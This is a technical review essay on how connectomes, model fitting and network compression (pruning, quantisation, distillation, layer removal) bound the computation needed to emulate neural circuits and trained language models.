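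Degeneracy is unsurprising when a circuit has many more adjustable properties than its output has features, as *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* argues in general terms. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* (Fournier, Alonso and Marder, 2025) illustrates this with 100 model pyloric circuits, each with 34 adjustable conductances and an output described by 11 features. The study changed the conductances at random, 1,000 times for each size of change. All 100 circuits tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to their cells' ion channels. Part of the gap may arise because each test changed 27 channel conductances at once but only seven synapses. Even so, the result complicates inferring function from a connectome, which records synapses but not channels.

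A circuit's complexity may be necessary even where degeneracy makes it look spare. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eve Marder, May/June 2020* (2020), Marder notes that animals have to move smoothly between modes of operation, such as walking slowly and walking quickly. A model with three kinds of ion channel can imitate one mode of a neuron with eight, but it tends to jump abruptly when conditions change. One hypothesis is that neurons have many channels with overlapping jobs because the overlap makes these transitions smooth. If so, simplifying the circuit until it only just produces one rhythm will remove parts that the animal needs. The computation needed to emulate the circuit then depends on how many of its modes the emulator must cover.

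### A microprocessor as a test animal

Neuroscientists can rarely check whether they have inferred a circuit's function correctly, because nobody knows the answer. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers understand completely, the 3,510-transistor processor of an early Atari games console. Others had already photographed the chip, traced its wiring and written a simulator that tracks every transistor. Jonas and Kording treated loading each of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as a separate behaviour.

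| Analysis | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Groups that store a state, invert a signal or control registers (small stores for numbers) | The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups do not explain how it carries out instructions |
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect and 1,560 stopped every game | The other 385 looked specific to certain games but did general jobs such as adding |
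| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness | The tuned transistors that the researchers displayed had no direct role in setting it |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that differed by region, much like those of brains | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Registers influence the accumulator, which holds results | In *Pitfall*, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers |
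| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip uses those signals to process information |

In some ways this was an easy test, because the chip is deterministic, its parts are alike, and the researchers could record all of them. But a processor is built to run any program, and the code for *Donkey Kong* is stored in the game cartridge, so no analysis of the chip alone could find the game. A brain stores much of what it has learned in its synapses, so studying its structure could reveal more. Jonas and Kording also acknowledge that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation.

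Programmers could still reproduce the chip's behaviour without any of these analyses, because they knew its wiring diagram and the rule that each transistor follows. A connectome could therefore be used to set an upper limit on the computation needed to emulate a circuit long before anyone can explain it, provided that researchers know the corresponding rule for neurons.

### Where anatomy predicts poorly: the worm

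*C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and several laboratories have mapped their connections. Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested how well the map predicts the flow of signals (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2023). They used light to activate one neuron in the worm's head every 30 seconds while filming calcium signals in the others. In 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

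The researchers compared these responses with a simulation built from the connectome. The simulation set each connection's strength from its number of synapses and its sign from gene expression, and let signals travel along every path. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But over all pairs R² was below zero, so guessing the average response for every pair would have done better. When the researchers fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements and kept only the wiring fixed, agreement improved but was still poor.

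Some of the missing influence travels outside the synapses. Many neurons release small proteins called neuropeptides, which diffuse through the surrounding fluid to cells with the right receptors. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally. Anatomy predicted the mutants' responses somewhat better than those of normal worms, and the researchers identified 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through neuropeptides. Some of these signals arrived in under a second, so neuropeptides do more than slowly adjust mood or arousal.

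The disagreement may make the connectome look less informative than it is. The added genes made the worms sluggish, and the researchers immobilised them for the recordings. Responses varied from trial to trial, and the simulation relied on assumed time constants and response curves that may be wrong. The researchers also note that diffusing signals probably matter more in an animal this small than in a mammal. But some of the evidence does not depend on the simulation. Many neuron pairs with direct synapses showed no response in a strict statistical test, and one neuron with few, weak connections strongly affected cells it is barely wired to.

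### Where anatomy predicts well: the fly

The part of the fly's brain that processes vision contains hundreds of similar columns, one for each facet of the eye, and they repeat much more clearly than cortical columns do. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp et al., 2024) uses this repetition to build a model with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1,513,231 connections. The model assumes that neurons of one type have the same properties and that a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses. This leaves only 734 adjustable parameters, about one for every 2,000 connections.

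They set those numbers by training the network to detect motion in video clips, without using any recordings of neurons. They trained 50 such models from the same connectome and compared the predictions of the best ten with the results of 26 earlier studies. Experiments had shown whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to darkness, and the models' median prediction was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect the direction of motion and that the cells that provide their input do not. The models got some details wrong, including how Tm4 cells respond to flashes.

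Lappalainen and colleagues then removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered. With the full connectome but random values for the other parameters, the network still accurately predicted cells' preferences for light or dark. It predicted motion detection poorly, so those predictions also required training on the task. Wiring between whole cell types, without cell-by-cell detail, was not enough even with training. When all excitatory types were merged into one and all inhibitory types into another, the model did no better than one with random parameters.

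Training sometimes produced different solutions. The 50 models differed in their predictions for T4c, a cell that responds to upward motion in real flies. T4c preferred upward motion in one group of models, downward motion in another, and neither in a third. Their average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively, so the error was only 0.4% higher in the group that preferred the wrong direction. One recording from T4c would rule out the wrong groups. It would also determine the preferences of two other cell types, Mi4 and Mi9, whose roles are swapped in the models that prefer downward motion.

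Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar (2025) have studied this problem theoretically. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical* summarizes such work as showing that a fixed wiring diagram often allows many patterns of activity, but that recordings from a small subset of neurons can identify the right one. In the pair of neurons that inhibit each other, for example, researchers can infer w from one cell's activity during and after a brief input, and w determines the activity of both cells. A recording is informative only if the recorded cell's activity depends on the unknown properties of the others, so recording an isolated or redundant cell would add little.

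### Why the two results differ

The fly researchers had advantages that the worm researchers lacked. Earlier experiments had shown that this part of the fly's brain detects motion, so the researchers knew what to train the network to do. They could also group the neurons into types with hundreds of members each, whereas most types in the worm have only two. Decades of recordings let them check the predictions and could help them choose between the models. Much of what the fly model needed therefore came from studies of function, not from the connectome.

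Sparse wiring probably helped too. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, treated each as a brain with a known connectome, and tried to recover its activity by training a copy on the same task. When they gave the copy the pattern of connections but not their strengths, the correlation between its responses and the original's was 0.85 if 10% of possible connections existed and 0.38 if 80% did. When they also gave it noisy estimates of the strengths, the correlation exceeded 0.9 in both cases.

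The two tests also measured different things. Lappalainen and colleagues mainly tested whether cells had the right preferences, while Randi and colleagues tested the size of the response in every pair of neurons. A model can get the sign of every preference right and still predict response sizes badly. The comparison shows that researchers can infer more from a connectome when they ask a narrower question about a circuit whose function they know, but it does not show that flies are easier to understand than worms.

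### Predictions in flies and mice since 2024

A stronger test is to predict something nobody has measured and then measure it. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) inferred from the fly connectome that three subtypes of a cell called Dm3 help detect the orientation of edges. Kyllmann and Keesey report that recordings in living flies later confirmed the prediction. They also describe a simulation of the fly's nerve cord, the counterpart of our spinal cord, in which a neuron called DNb08 produced rhythmic activity. Nobody had tested DNb08 before. When experimenters activated it in real flies, the legs moved rhythmically in a pattern different from walking.

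The review gathers many such successes but does not report how many predictions from connectomes failed, and researchers are more likely to publish the confirmed ones. Still, a prediction about one untested neuron and one movement is less likely to be confirmed by coincidence. Successes like these also depend on assumptions beyond the wiring. For instance, the nerve cord simulation needed a firing rule for every cell.

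Researchers have mapped only pieces of the mouse brain, the largest about a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. Most of the long-range input to such a piece comes from cells outside the map. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks* describes artificial networks whose starting weights and layout came from about 12,000 mouse neurons with both known connections and recorded activity. These networks outperformed ordinary ones on decision-making tasks. This suggests that mouse wiring is a useful starting point for learning, but it is not evidence that the wiring predicts what the mouse's own neurons do.

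*Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* addresses that question more directly, though without a connectome. It fits artificial networks to recordings from mice, then tests whether they can predict what happens when an experimenter uses light to switch some neurons on or off. Generic networks fitted to normal activity predicted these interventions poorly. Networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory cells and realistic spikes did better. Lynn's models are also based on recordings of normal activity, so they may predict interventions poorly too.

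### What to add to the diagram

Before claiming to know a circuit's input-output mapping, researchers need the sign and approximate strength of its connections, a rule for how each type of cell responds, and some measure of the signals that bypass synapses. They should fit many models instead of one, and record from the cells on which the models disagree most. They also need a control with the same wiring but random values for everything else. In the fly, that control predicted which cells prefer light and which prefer dark, so predicting those preferences alone would not have been evidence that training had found the right mechanism.

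To support a causal claim, researchers must predict the effect of an intervention and then carry it out. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes doing this for a whole brain by stimulating neurons with light and using the connectome as a first guess about which cells can affect one another. This greatly reduces the number of effects to estimate. The paper also predicts that much of the fly brain's activity divides into small, nearly independent circuits, which experimenters could test one at a time.

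To show what a circuit contributes to the animal, researchers have to silence it during more than one behaviour. An experimenter who tested the Atari chip on only one game could have mistaken a general-purpose adder for a circuit specific to that game. Testing under extreme conditions also helps. Marder's group found that crabs with different underlying circuits keep similar rhythms over a wide range of temperature and acidity, and the differences show only when conditions are extreme enough to make the rhythm fail.

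Estimating a circuit's computational cost requires less than explaining how the circuit works. The fly model performs about one multiplication and one addition per connection, or roughly 3 million FLOPs per time step. Its 1.5 million connections share 734 parameters, which makes the model easier to train but does not reduce this arithmetic. Three million FLOPs per time step would be an upper limit on the cost of emulating the circuit if the model reproduced the neurons' responses to a stated accuracy, but most tests so far have checked only the cells' preferences and the rough shape of their responses.

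## Compressing trained networks to find what they need

Researchers have every weight of a trained artificial network, so unlike neuroscientists, they can delete or alter any part, run the network again on the same inputs and compare the results. Engineers do this to make networks cheaper to run, but each attempt also tests how much of the network its behaviour depends on. If a network still works after losing half its parameters, the other half was enough for whatever the engineers tested. That half is an upper limit on what the tested behaviour requires, as the emulators were for the rat neuron. A failure shows much less, because another way of cutting might have worked.

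The experimenter has to decide what to cut, which data will guide the cutting, and how to score the result. Much of the disagreement about how far networks can shrink comes from the choice of score.

Most recent experiments use language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, a small network that processes each token separately. Each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which passes to the next layer.

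### How the four methods work

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. In the simplest version, an engineer trains a network, sets its smallest weights to zero, trains the rest a little longer and repeats. But a weight's size is only a crude guide to its importance. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla estimated how much the error would rise if they deleted a weight w as hw²/2, where h measures how sharply the error curves as that weight changes. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 200 scores 1.0, while a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.5 scores 0.25, so their method would delete the larger weight first. If the pruned network still works after the remaining weights are retrained, it can do without the deleted connections. This doesn't show that the smaller network could have learned the task from scratch. Pruning saves arithmetic only if the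 hardware can skip the zeros.

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. The engineer takes a group of weights, often 128, finds the smallest and the largest, divides the range between them into equally spaced levels and stores the nearest level for each weight. Four bits give 16 levels. If the group runs from −0.30 to 0.45, the levels are 0.05 apart and a weight of 0.12 becomes 0.10. With two bits, the four levels are 0.25 apart and the same weight becomes 0.20.

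Better methods run sample texts, called calibration data, through the model. GPTQ rounds the weights in stages, adjusting those not yet rounded to cancel the errors. AWQ protects the weights that handle the strongest signals. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, found that random tokens were good enough for calibrating an 8-bit version of a small model but reduced accuracy at 4 bits. A successful quantisation shows that the network does not depend on the exact values of its weights. It gives an upper limit on the memory the network needs but not on FLOPs, because in the usual 4-bit format the computer still does all the multiplications, and does them at 16 bits.

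Distillation trains a smaller network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained the student on the teacher's probabilities as well as on the right answers. They divided the teacher's raw scores by a "temperature", which evens out the probabilities. Raw scores of 10, 5 and 0 normally give probabilities of 99.3%, 0.7% and almost nothing. At a temperature of 5 they give 67%, 24% and 9%, so the student can learn how the teacher ranks the wrong answers. In one test, a student recognised most handwritten 3s even though the images used to distil it included no 3s.

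Beniaguev and colleagues similarly trained a student network to copy a teacher, in their case a simulated neuron. The engineer chooses the student's design and the inputs on which it copies the teacher. A successful student sets an upper limit on the computation needed to emulate the teacher on similar inputs, but it may work in a completely different way.

In layer removal, engineers run sample text through the model, measure how much each layer changes the residual stream, and delete the layers that change it least. They usually then fine-tune the remaining layers by training them briefly on more examples. The shortened model can still work because the residual stream is a running total that each layer only adds to, so the layer after a gap receives roughly its usual input. Removing a quarter of the layers saves about a quarter of the arithmetic.

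### What a model of 70 billion parameters loses at 4 bits

Seventy billion parameters take 140 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Each group of weights also needs a record of its range, and storing one 16-bit number for every 128 weights brings the 4-bit total to about 36 gigabytes. Engineers usually keep some parts of the model at higher precision too. Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Accuracy* that 4-bit storage shrank their models about 3.4-fold instead of fourfold.

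Kurtić and colleagues compressed Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, to 4-bit weights. Jang, Yang and colleagues (*Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, 2026) did the same to newer models of around 30 billion parameters and tested them as customer-service agents, which talk with a simulated customer and use software tools to solve the customer's problem.

| Model | Test | Score at 16 bits | Score at 4 bits |
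|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Average of seven general tests | 84.4 | 84.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Average of six harder tests | 41.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Questions about long documents | 83.3 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Short programming problems | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Telecom customer service | 66.7 | 65.4 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | Telecom customer service | 96.3 | 96.9 |

These losses are small. When Jang and colleagues repeated one of their runs, the score moved by about 1.5 points, so the two differences they measured could be noise. But some models do worse, and *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that one called L1 lost significant accuracy at 4 bits on law, maths and science questions.

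The usual methods cannot reduce precision much further without harming performance. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) reports that a Llama model with 3 billion parameters had a perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between) of 11.0 at 16 bits. Quantizing it with GPTQ raised this to 12.0 at about 4 bits, 15.2 at about 3 bits and 358 at about 2 bits. Another rounding method, HPTQ, kept it to 22.6 at about 2 bits, so much of the collapse came from GPTQ rather than the model. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested tool use in three models, found a similar limit and advises against running them below 3 bits. The precision a weight needs also differs from the amount of information it stores.

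### Whether language models use their depth

A layer can build on the results of the layers before it, so a deeper model could in principle solve a problem in more steps. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested whether models do this. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems, skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the output of each later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network had a large effect on later layers, but skipping one in the second half had little effect on them and hardly affected the processing of later tokens. The second half still mattered for predicting the next token, and Csordás and colleagues conclude that it mainly refines the probabilities of possible next tokens, using information from the first half.

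If models used depth to combine intermediate results, they should use more layers on harder problems. The researchers found no sign of this on harder maths problems or on questions with more steps, though they used only 20 examples at each level. They also trained linear maps to predict the internal activity of a 14-billion-parameter model from that of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Each layer best matched the layer at the same relative depth in the other model, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more layers.

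Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this to models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They looked for the layer at which a model switches from building up information to refining its prediction, and found it at a roughly constant fraction of the depth, whatever the size of the model or the difficulty of the task. For the largest model on school maths problems, it was layer 46, 57 or 59 of 64, depending on the measure. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are unstable, and for one small model, a single measure put the switch at layer 20 on one test and layer 1 on another.

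Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, found some evidence to the contrary with a more controlled task. Their prompts were stories such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", and the model had to name Elizabeth's relationship to Michael in one token. The stories linked two to ten relationships. In several of the larger models, the right answer emerged several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. Models fine-tuned on the task showed the difference more consistently, especially when the training did not have to preserve their general language ability. The earlier studies could have missed this effect because they averaged over all the tokens of an answer, many of which are easy to predict.

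Removing layers permanently is a harsher test, and it shows that layers with little measurable effect can still be necessary. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models and fine-tuned the rest on answers written by the original model, a form of distillation. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters kept about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks that required it to write an answer. To help the cut models with school maths, they then trained all the remaining weights on worked solutions to similar problems. This raised Llama's score from 0.9% to 51.5%, still below the 79.3% it had scored before the cut.

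Shrestha and colleagues also removed single layers and asked for sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, scoring only the first token of the answer. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed some of Llama's middle layers, so the cut damaged the arithmetic itself as well as the model's ability to write long solutions. Even much longer retraining may not restore the lost performance. A publicly released model that lost half its layers and was then distilled on about 94 billion tokens kept only half of the original's score on school maths. This is weaker evidence, because its designers cut and trained it differently. Shrestha and colleagues do not claim that recovery is impossible.

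Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, found an even larger gap between tests. As they removed layers from Qwen3-8B, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slowly, but its score on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition was close to zero once 10% of the layers were gone. With two or three layers missing, the model gained little from writing longer reasoning, and fine-tuning on 10,000 examples only partly repaired the damage.

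Longer answers give a model more chances to make a mistake, which may explain part of the difference. Suppose a cut adds a one-in-1,000 chance, at each token, of an error that ruins the answer. A five-token answer would then avoid such an error 99.5% of the time, but a 5,000-token solution would avoid one only 0.7% of the time. This exaggerates the damage because models can correct some of their errors, but a multiple-choice test could easily miss a fault that ruins long solutions.

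### Replacing non-linear parts with linear ones

A feed-forward block multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Without the non-linear function, the two matrices could be multiplied together into a single matrix. In a common design with inputs of width d, the block has about 8d² weights and the single matrix has d², so using the single matrix instead takes about an eighth of the arithmetic.

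Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, recorded each block's inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, replaced the block with the linear formula that best fitted them, and measured perplexity on other text. In GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 36 layers, replacing any one block raised perplexity by at most 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the smallest rise from replacing a block was 1.9%, but replacing the first block raised perplexity by 513%. In two smaller Pythia models, the smallest rises among the blocks tested were 7% to 9%. These figures are for replacing one block at a time. If 24 replacements each raised perplexity by 2% and the effects multiplied, the total rise would be 61%.

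Balogh also replaced four blocks of GPT-2 Medium at once with linear formulas and fine-tuned the model, which lowered perplexity by 10.2% relative to the original. But fine-tuning the unaltered model lowered it by 14.8%, so the model with four linear blocks had a perplexity about 5% higher than this control. Another version, which used a small classifier to choose between the linear formula and the full block for each token, lowered perplexity by 17.3%. This is only slightly better than the control, which is weak support for Balogh's conclusion that the non-linear blocks were harmful.

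The classifier could often send a quarter or more of the tokens to the linear formula with almost no loss in performance, although it was poor at picking out the tokens that needed the full block. This worked because the block made little difference for most tokens and a large difference for only a few. The word itself did not reliably predict whether the block was needed, since a list of difficult words from one set of texts did not work on another. Ujfalussy and colleagues found something similar in dendrites, where a simple sum predicted most of the voltage and the complicated parts mattered mainly during large voltage rises.

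These models are small and old, and perplexity on encyclopaedia text is an undemanding test. The *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), a network for solving abstract visual puzzles, depends much more on its non-linear parts. It solved 53.75% of puzzles at the first attempt, but only 29.75% with a simpler non-linear rule in its feed-forward blocks, and 2% without the non-linear step in its attention parts. Much of an average language model's processing of ordinary text seems to be nearly linear, but this is little evidence about how networks process hard problems.

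### What average scores hide

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained networks to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, with 30 copies at each level of pruning to separate real changes from chance differences between training runs. Pruning 90% of the weights reduced average accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%, but accuracy on 637 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. A few classes lost a lot, while the gains elsewhere were smaller and more spread out. Quantisation, which here meant storing the weights as 8-bit numbers, affected at most 144 classes. This effect was modest, since about 50 classes would pass the 5% significance test by chance.

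Hooker and colleagues also picked out the images on which the pruned networks usually gave a different answer from the originals. With 90% of the weights pruned, these were about 10% of the test images. Even the unpruned networks got only 40% of them right. The 85 people who examined a sample judged that 44% of these images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, and that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label. Both figures were 9% for other images. Some of the lost weights may therefore have helped the networks with rare and difficult cases, and others may only have helped them memorise mistakes in the data. Pruned networks also did worse than the originals on images with blur, noise and other corruptions, and the gap grew as the researchers removed more weights.

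Knowledge of obscure facts seems to be fragile too. *Any-Rate* (2026) compares versions of Llama 3.1 8B stored at 2.5 and 2 bits per weight. At the lower precision, scores fell from 71% to 61% on choosing the most sensible of four endings to a passage, from 42% to 21% on trivia questions, and from 37% to 6% on school maths. Guessing would score 25% on the passages and almost nothing on the other two tests. The model therefore lost about a fifth of its above-chance score on the passages, half on trivia and five-sixths on maths. This does not prove that obscure facts are lost first, because the trivia test also requires the model to write the answer instead of choosing it. A better test would sort facts by how often they appear in the training data.

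Tests of agents can also miss damage from compression if they let the model recover from errors. In the customer-service tests, Gemma-4-31B scored almost the same at 16 and 4 bits, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The test allows ten failed calls per conversation, and the model usually recovered before reaching that limit. When Jang and colleagues counted only the conversations that succeeded with at most two failed calls, the gap between the versions grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points.

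The model already made almost all of these errors at 16 bits. Only 0.18% of the wrong calls at 4 bits named a tool that the 16-bit model had never wrongly called. Rounding most likely changes decisions that were already close. Qwen-3.6 rarely made such errors, so rounding had almost nothing to amplify. Errors rose significantly in only two of the ten combinations of model and test, and one of those rises was small, from 0.3% to 1.2%.

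Mehboob and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy in 4-bit models that write programs and test them. However, their models solved only 5% to 14% of the problems at full precision, so a real loss would have been hard to detect. All six compressed versions of the Qwen models scored lower than the originals. One model also solved problems differently after compression. At 16 bits, it solved 17 without running any code and 10 after running some, while one 4-bit version solved none without running code and 25 after running some. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) describes a broader comparison by Dong and colleagues, in which 4-bit models lost 1% to 3% on planning and tool use but 10% to 15% on realistic applications.

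A compressed model can also fail at problems it is still able to solve. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, stored the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model at 3 bits. Its score on competition maths fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, and its average solution grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. In 52% of its failures, the model had reached the right answer at some point and then moved on. With the same 3-bit weights, lowering the probability of 50 tokens such as "wait" and "but" reduced these failures by up to 58% and raised accuracy by up to 14 points. Although the compressed weights take up less memory, writing 4.5 times as many tokens requires at least 4.5 times as much arithmetic.

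### Longer training leaves less slack

How well a network tolerates rounding also depends on its training. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 language models with between 30 and 220 million parameters. For a model of fixed size, more training data made rounding after training more harmful. At low enough precision, extra data eventually made the rounded model worse. They suggest that a model trained on more data stores more information in its weights, so disturbing them destroys more.

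*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports the same pattern in over 1,500 compressed versions of models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Its formula for the rise in a model's loss (its average prediction error) is

rise in loss = k × D^0.525 / (N^0.226 × P^5.50),

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the number of bits per weight and k a constant. Ten times as much data multiplies the damage by 3.3, and ten times as many parameters divides it by 1.7. Going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies it by almost 5.

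The trend looks more reliable than the formula's predictions for larger amounts of data. According to Kumar and colleagues, Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, or 16 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the formula predicts that 4-bit storage would raise the loss by more than 0.4, making perplexity about one and a half times as high. Kurtić and colleagues found that the 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B lost only about one point on average in the general tests. Benchmark scores and perplexity are different measures, but such a large rise in perplexity would probably have lowered the scores more.

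If the trend holds, a network that tolerates heavy rounding may not have finished learning. Its spare precision would then reflect incomplete training rather than a simple task. Measuring how far an early version of a model can shrink would therefore underestimate what the finished model needs.

### When a small model matches a large one

A large model and a small one can both answer 90% of a benchmark's questions correctly and still disagree on 20% of them, if each fails where the other succeeds. The score also covers only the kinds of question in the benchmark, and a small model may do well on those with a method that takes less computation than the large model's. For instance, a model can answer a multiple-choice question by eliminating bad options, even if it couldn't produce the answer itself. Shrestha's shortened Llama kept most of its multiple-choice performance but lost much of its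 ability to write solutions.

The small model therefore sets an upper limit on the computation needed to get that score on that benchmark. It would set a limit for emulating the large model only if it gave the same outputs, including the same mistakes, on the range of inputs that the large model handles. A lightly quantised copy may come close, since it keeps nearly all of the original's weights in slightly altered form. A student network trained on the large model's answers has no such connection to its weights, so the resemblance between the two needs more testing.

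Several checks help to tell a matched benchmark from a matched model:

- Compare the models' answers question by question, wrong answers included. The standard to meet is how often the large model agrees with itself on a second run.
- Compare the probabilities behind the answers, which can shift a long way before the top choice changes.
- Use inputs unlike the calibration or distillation data, such as another language, a specialist subject or text with errors in it. Report rare categories separately, along with how many would change by chance.
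- Include tasks with long solutions, and count the tokens and failed steps as well as the final successes.
- Reduce the number of errors the test allows and see whether a gap opens.
- Give the large model the same fine-tuning as the small one, so that gains from the extra training do not hide losses from the compression.
- Decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then check whether the data rule it out. A small test that finds no significant difference has not shown that the models are equal.
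- If the small model fails, try a cheap remedy, such as a different prompt or a limit on repetition, before concluding that the missing weights held the ability.

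## Separating what learning needs from what running needs

A network that works after pruning might not have been able to learn its task at the smaller size. Some structure may exist because a system needs it to learn, and may do little afterward, like the wooden frame that holds up a stone arch until the last stone is in place.

If so, there should be small systems that can do the finished job but that ordinary training, which starts from random weights and learns from examples, rarely or never finds. One working example is enough to show that a small system can do the job, but a failed training run shows only that one method didn't find such a system.

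### Adding with ten parameters

Adding two ten-digit numbers is a good test because people can work out suitable weights by hand. Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs a public contest to build the smallest transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that gets at least 99% of 10,000 sums right. Entrants can train the network or set its weights themselves. In April 2026, the smallest hand-set entry had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a trained network with 57 parameters, and calls the difference between what a network can represent and what training finds the "discoverability gap".

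The gap exists, but its size keeps changing. AI coding agents produced the first trained entries, which had 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. Several entrants then saw accuracy collapse below about 800 parameters, which looked like the minimum until others got well below it.

Some of the progress came from better training examples. Sums that carry through many digits, such as 9,999,999,999 + 1, are rare among random sums. Zarechnev made them common early in training and then phased them out on a fixed schedule. All three random starts then succeeded, compared with about one in ten under an earlier recipe. How large a network must be to learn therefore depends on how it is trained.

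These counts are a poor guide to FLOPs because the contest counts a shared parameter once. Zarechnev's network uses one set of ten weights for three jobs, and, as in the fly model, sharing weights does not reduce the amount of arithmetic.

### Shallow networks with deep teachers

*Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013) tested the idea on speech recognition, using networks that identify the speech sound at each moment of a recording. When trained on the correct labels, networks with one hidden layer did worse than a network with three, even with 15 times as many parameters. Ba and Caruana then trained nine deep convolutional networks, averaged their raw scores for each possible label, and trained shallow networks to reproduce the averages. The shallow networks saw the same 1.1 million examples as before, without the labels.

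| Network | Learned from | Parameters | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | Labels | 12 million | 23.1% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | Labels | 180 million | 23.6% |
| Three hidden layers | Labels | 12 million | 21.9% |
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | Teachers' scores | 12 million | 21.6% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | Teachers' scores | 180 million | 20.0% |
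| The nine teachers together | Labels | 125 million | 18.5% |

The network with 8,000 units could represent a better solution than the one it found when trained on the labels. Ba and Caruana suggest reasons why the teachers helped. Some labels were wrong, and the teachers may have corrected them. The teachers' scores also showed which sounds were easy to confuse, while each label gave only one sound. And shallow networks trained on labels began to fit quirks of the training examples before they had learned what the deep ones learned. Ba and Caruana conclude that the main obstacle was the training method rather than the capacity of shallow networks.

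The experiment shows that this task does not need depth, but the shallow student had as many parameters as the three-layer network it matched, so the result does not show that a shallow network needs less arithmetic. The students also never matched their teachers.

Depth mattered more for images. Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016), in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, used a similar method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position in the picture. Sixteen teachers together classified 93.8% of the photographs correctly. Students with about 31 million parameters reached 92.6% with four convolutional layers, 87.7% with one, and at best 74.3% with none.

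The same experiment gives a rough idea of how much depth helps by making learning easier. Among networks with 10 million parameters, four convolutional layers beat one by about 7 points when the networks learned from labels (91.8% against 84.6%) and by about 5 points when they learned from teachers (92.6% against 87.3%). Teaching therefore closed about a quarter of the gap. The rest may reflect what the task requires, or a part of the learning problem that distillation does not solve. Urban and colleagues searched widely for good training settings, which makes the second explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

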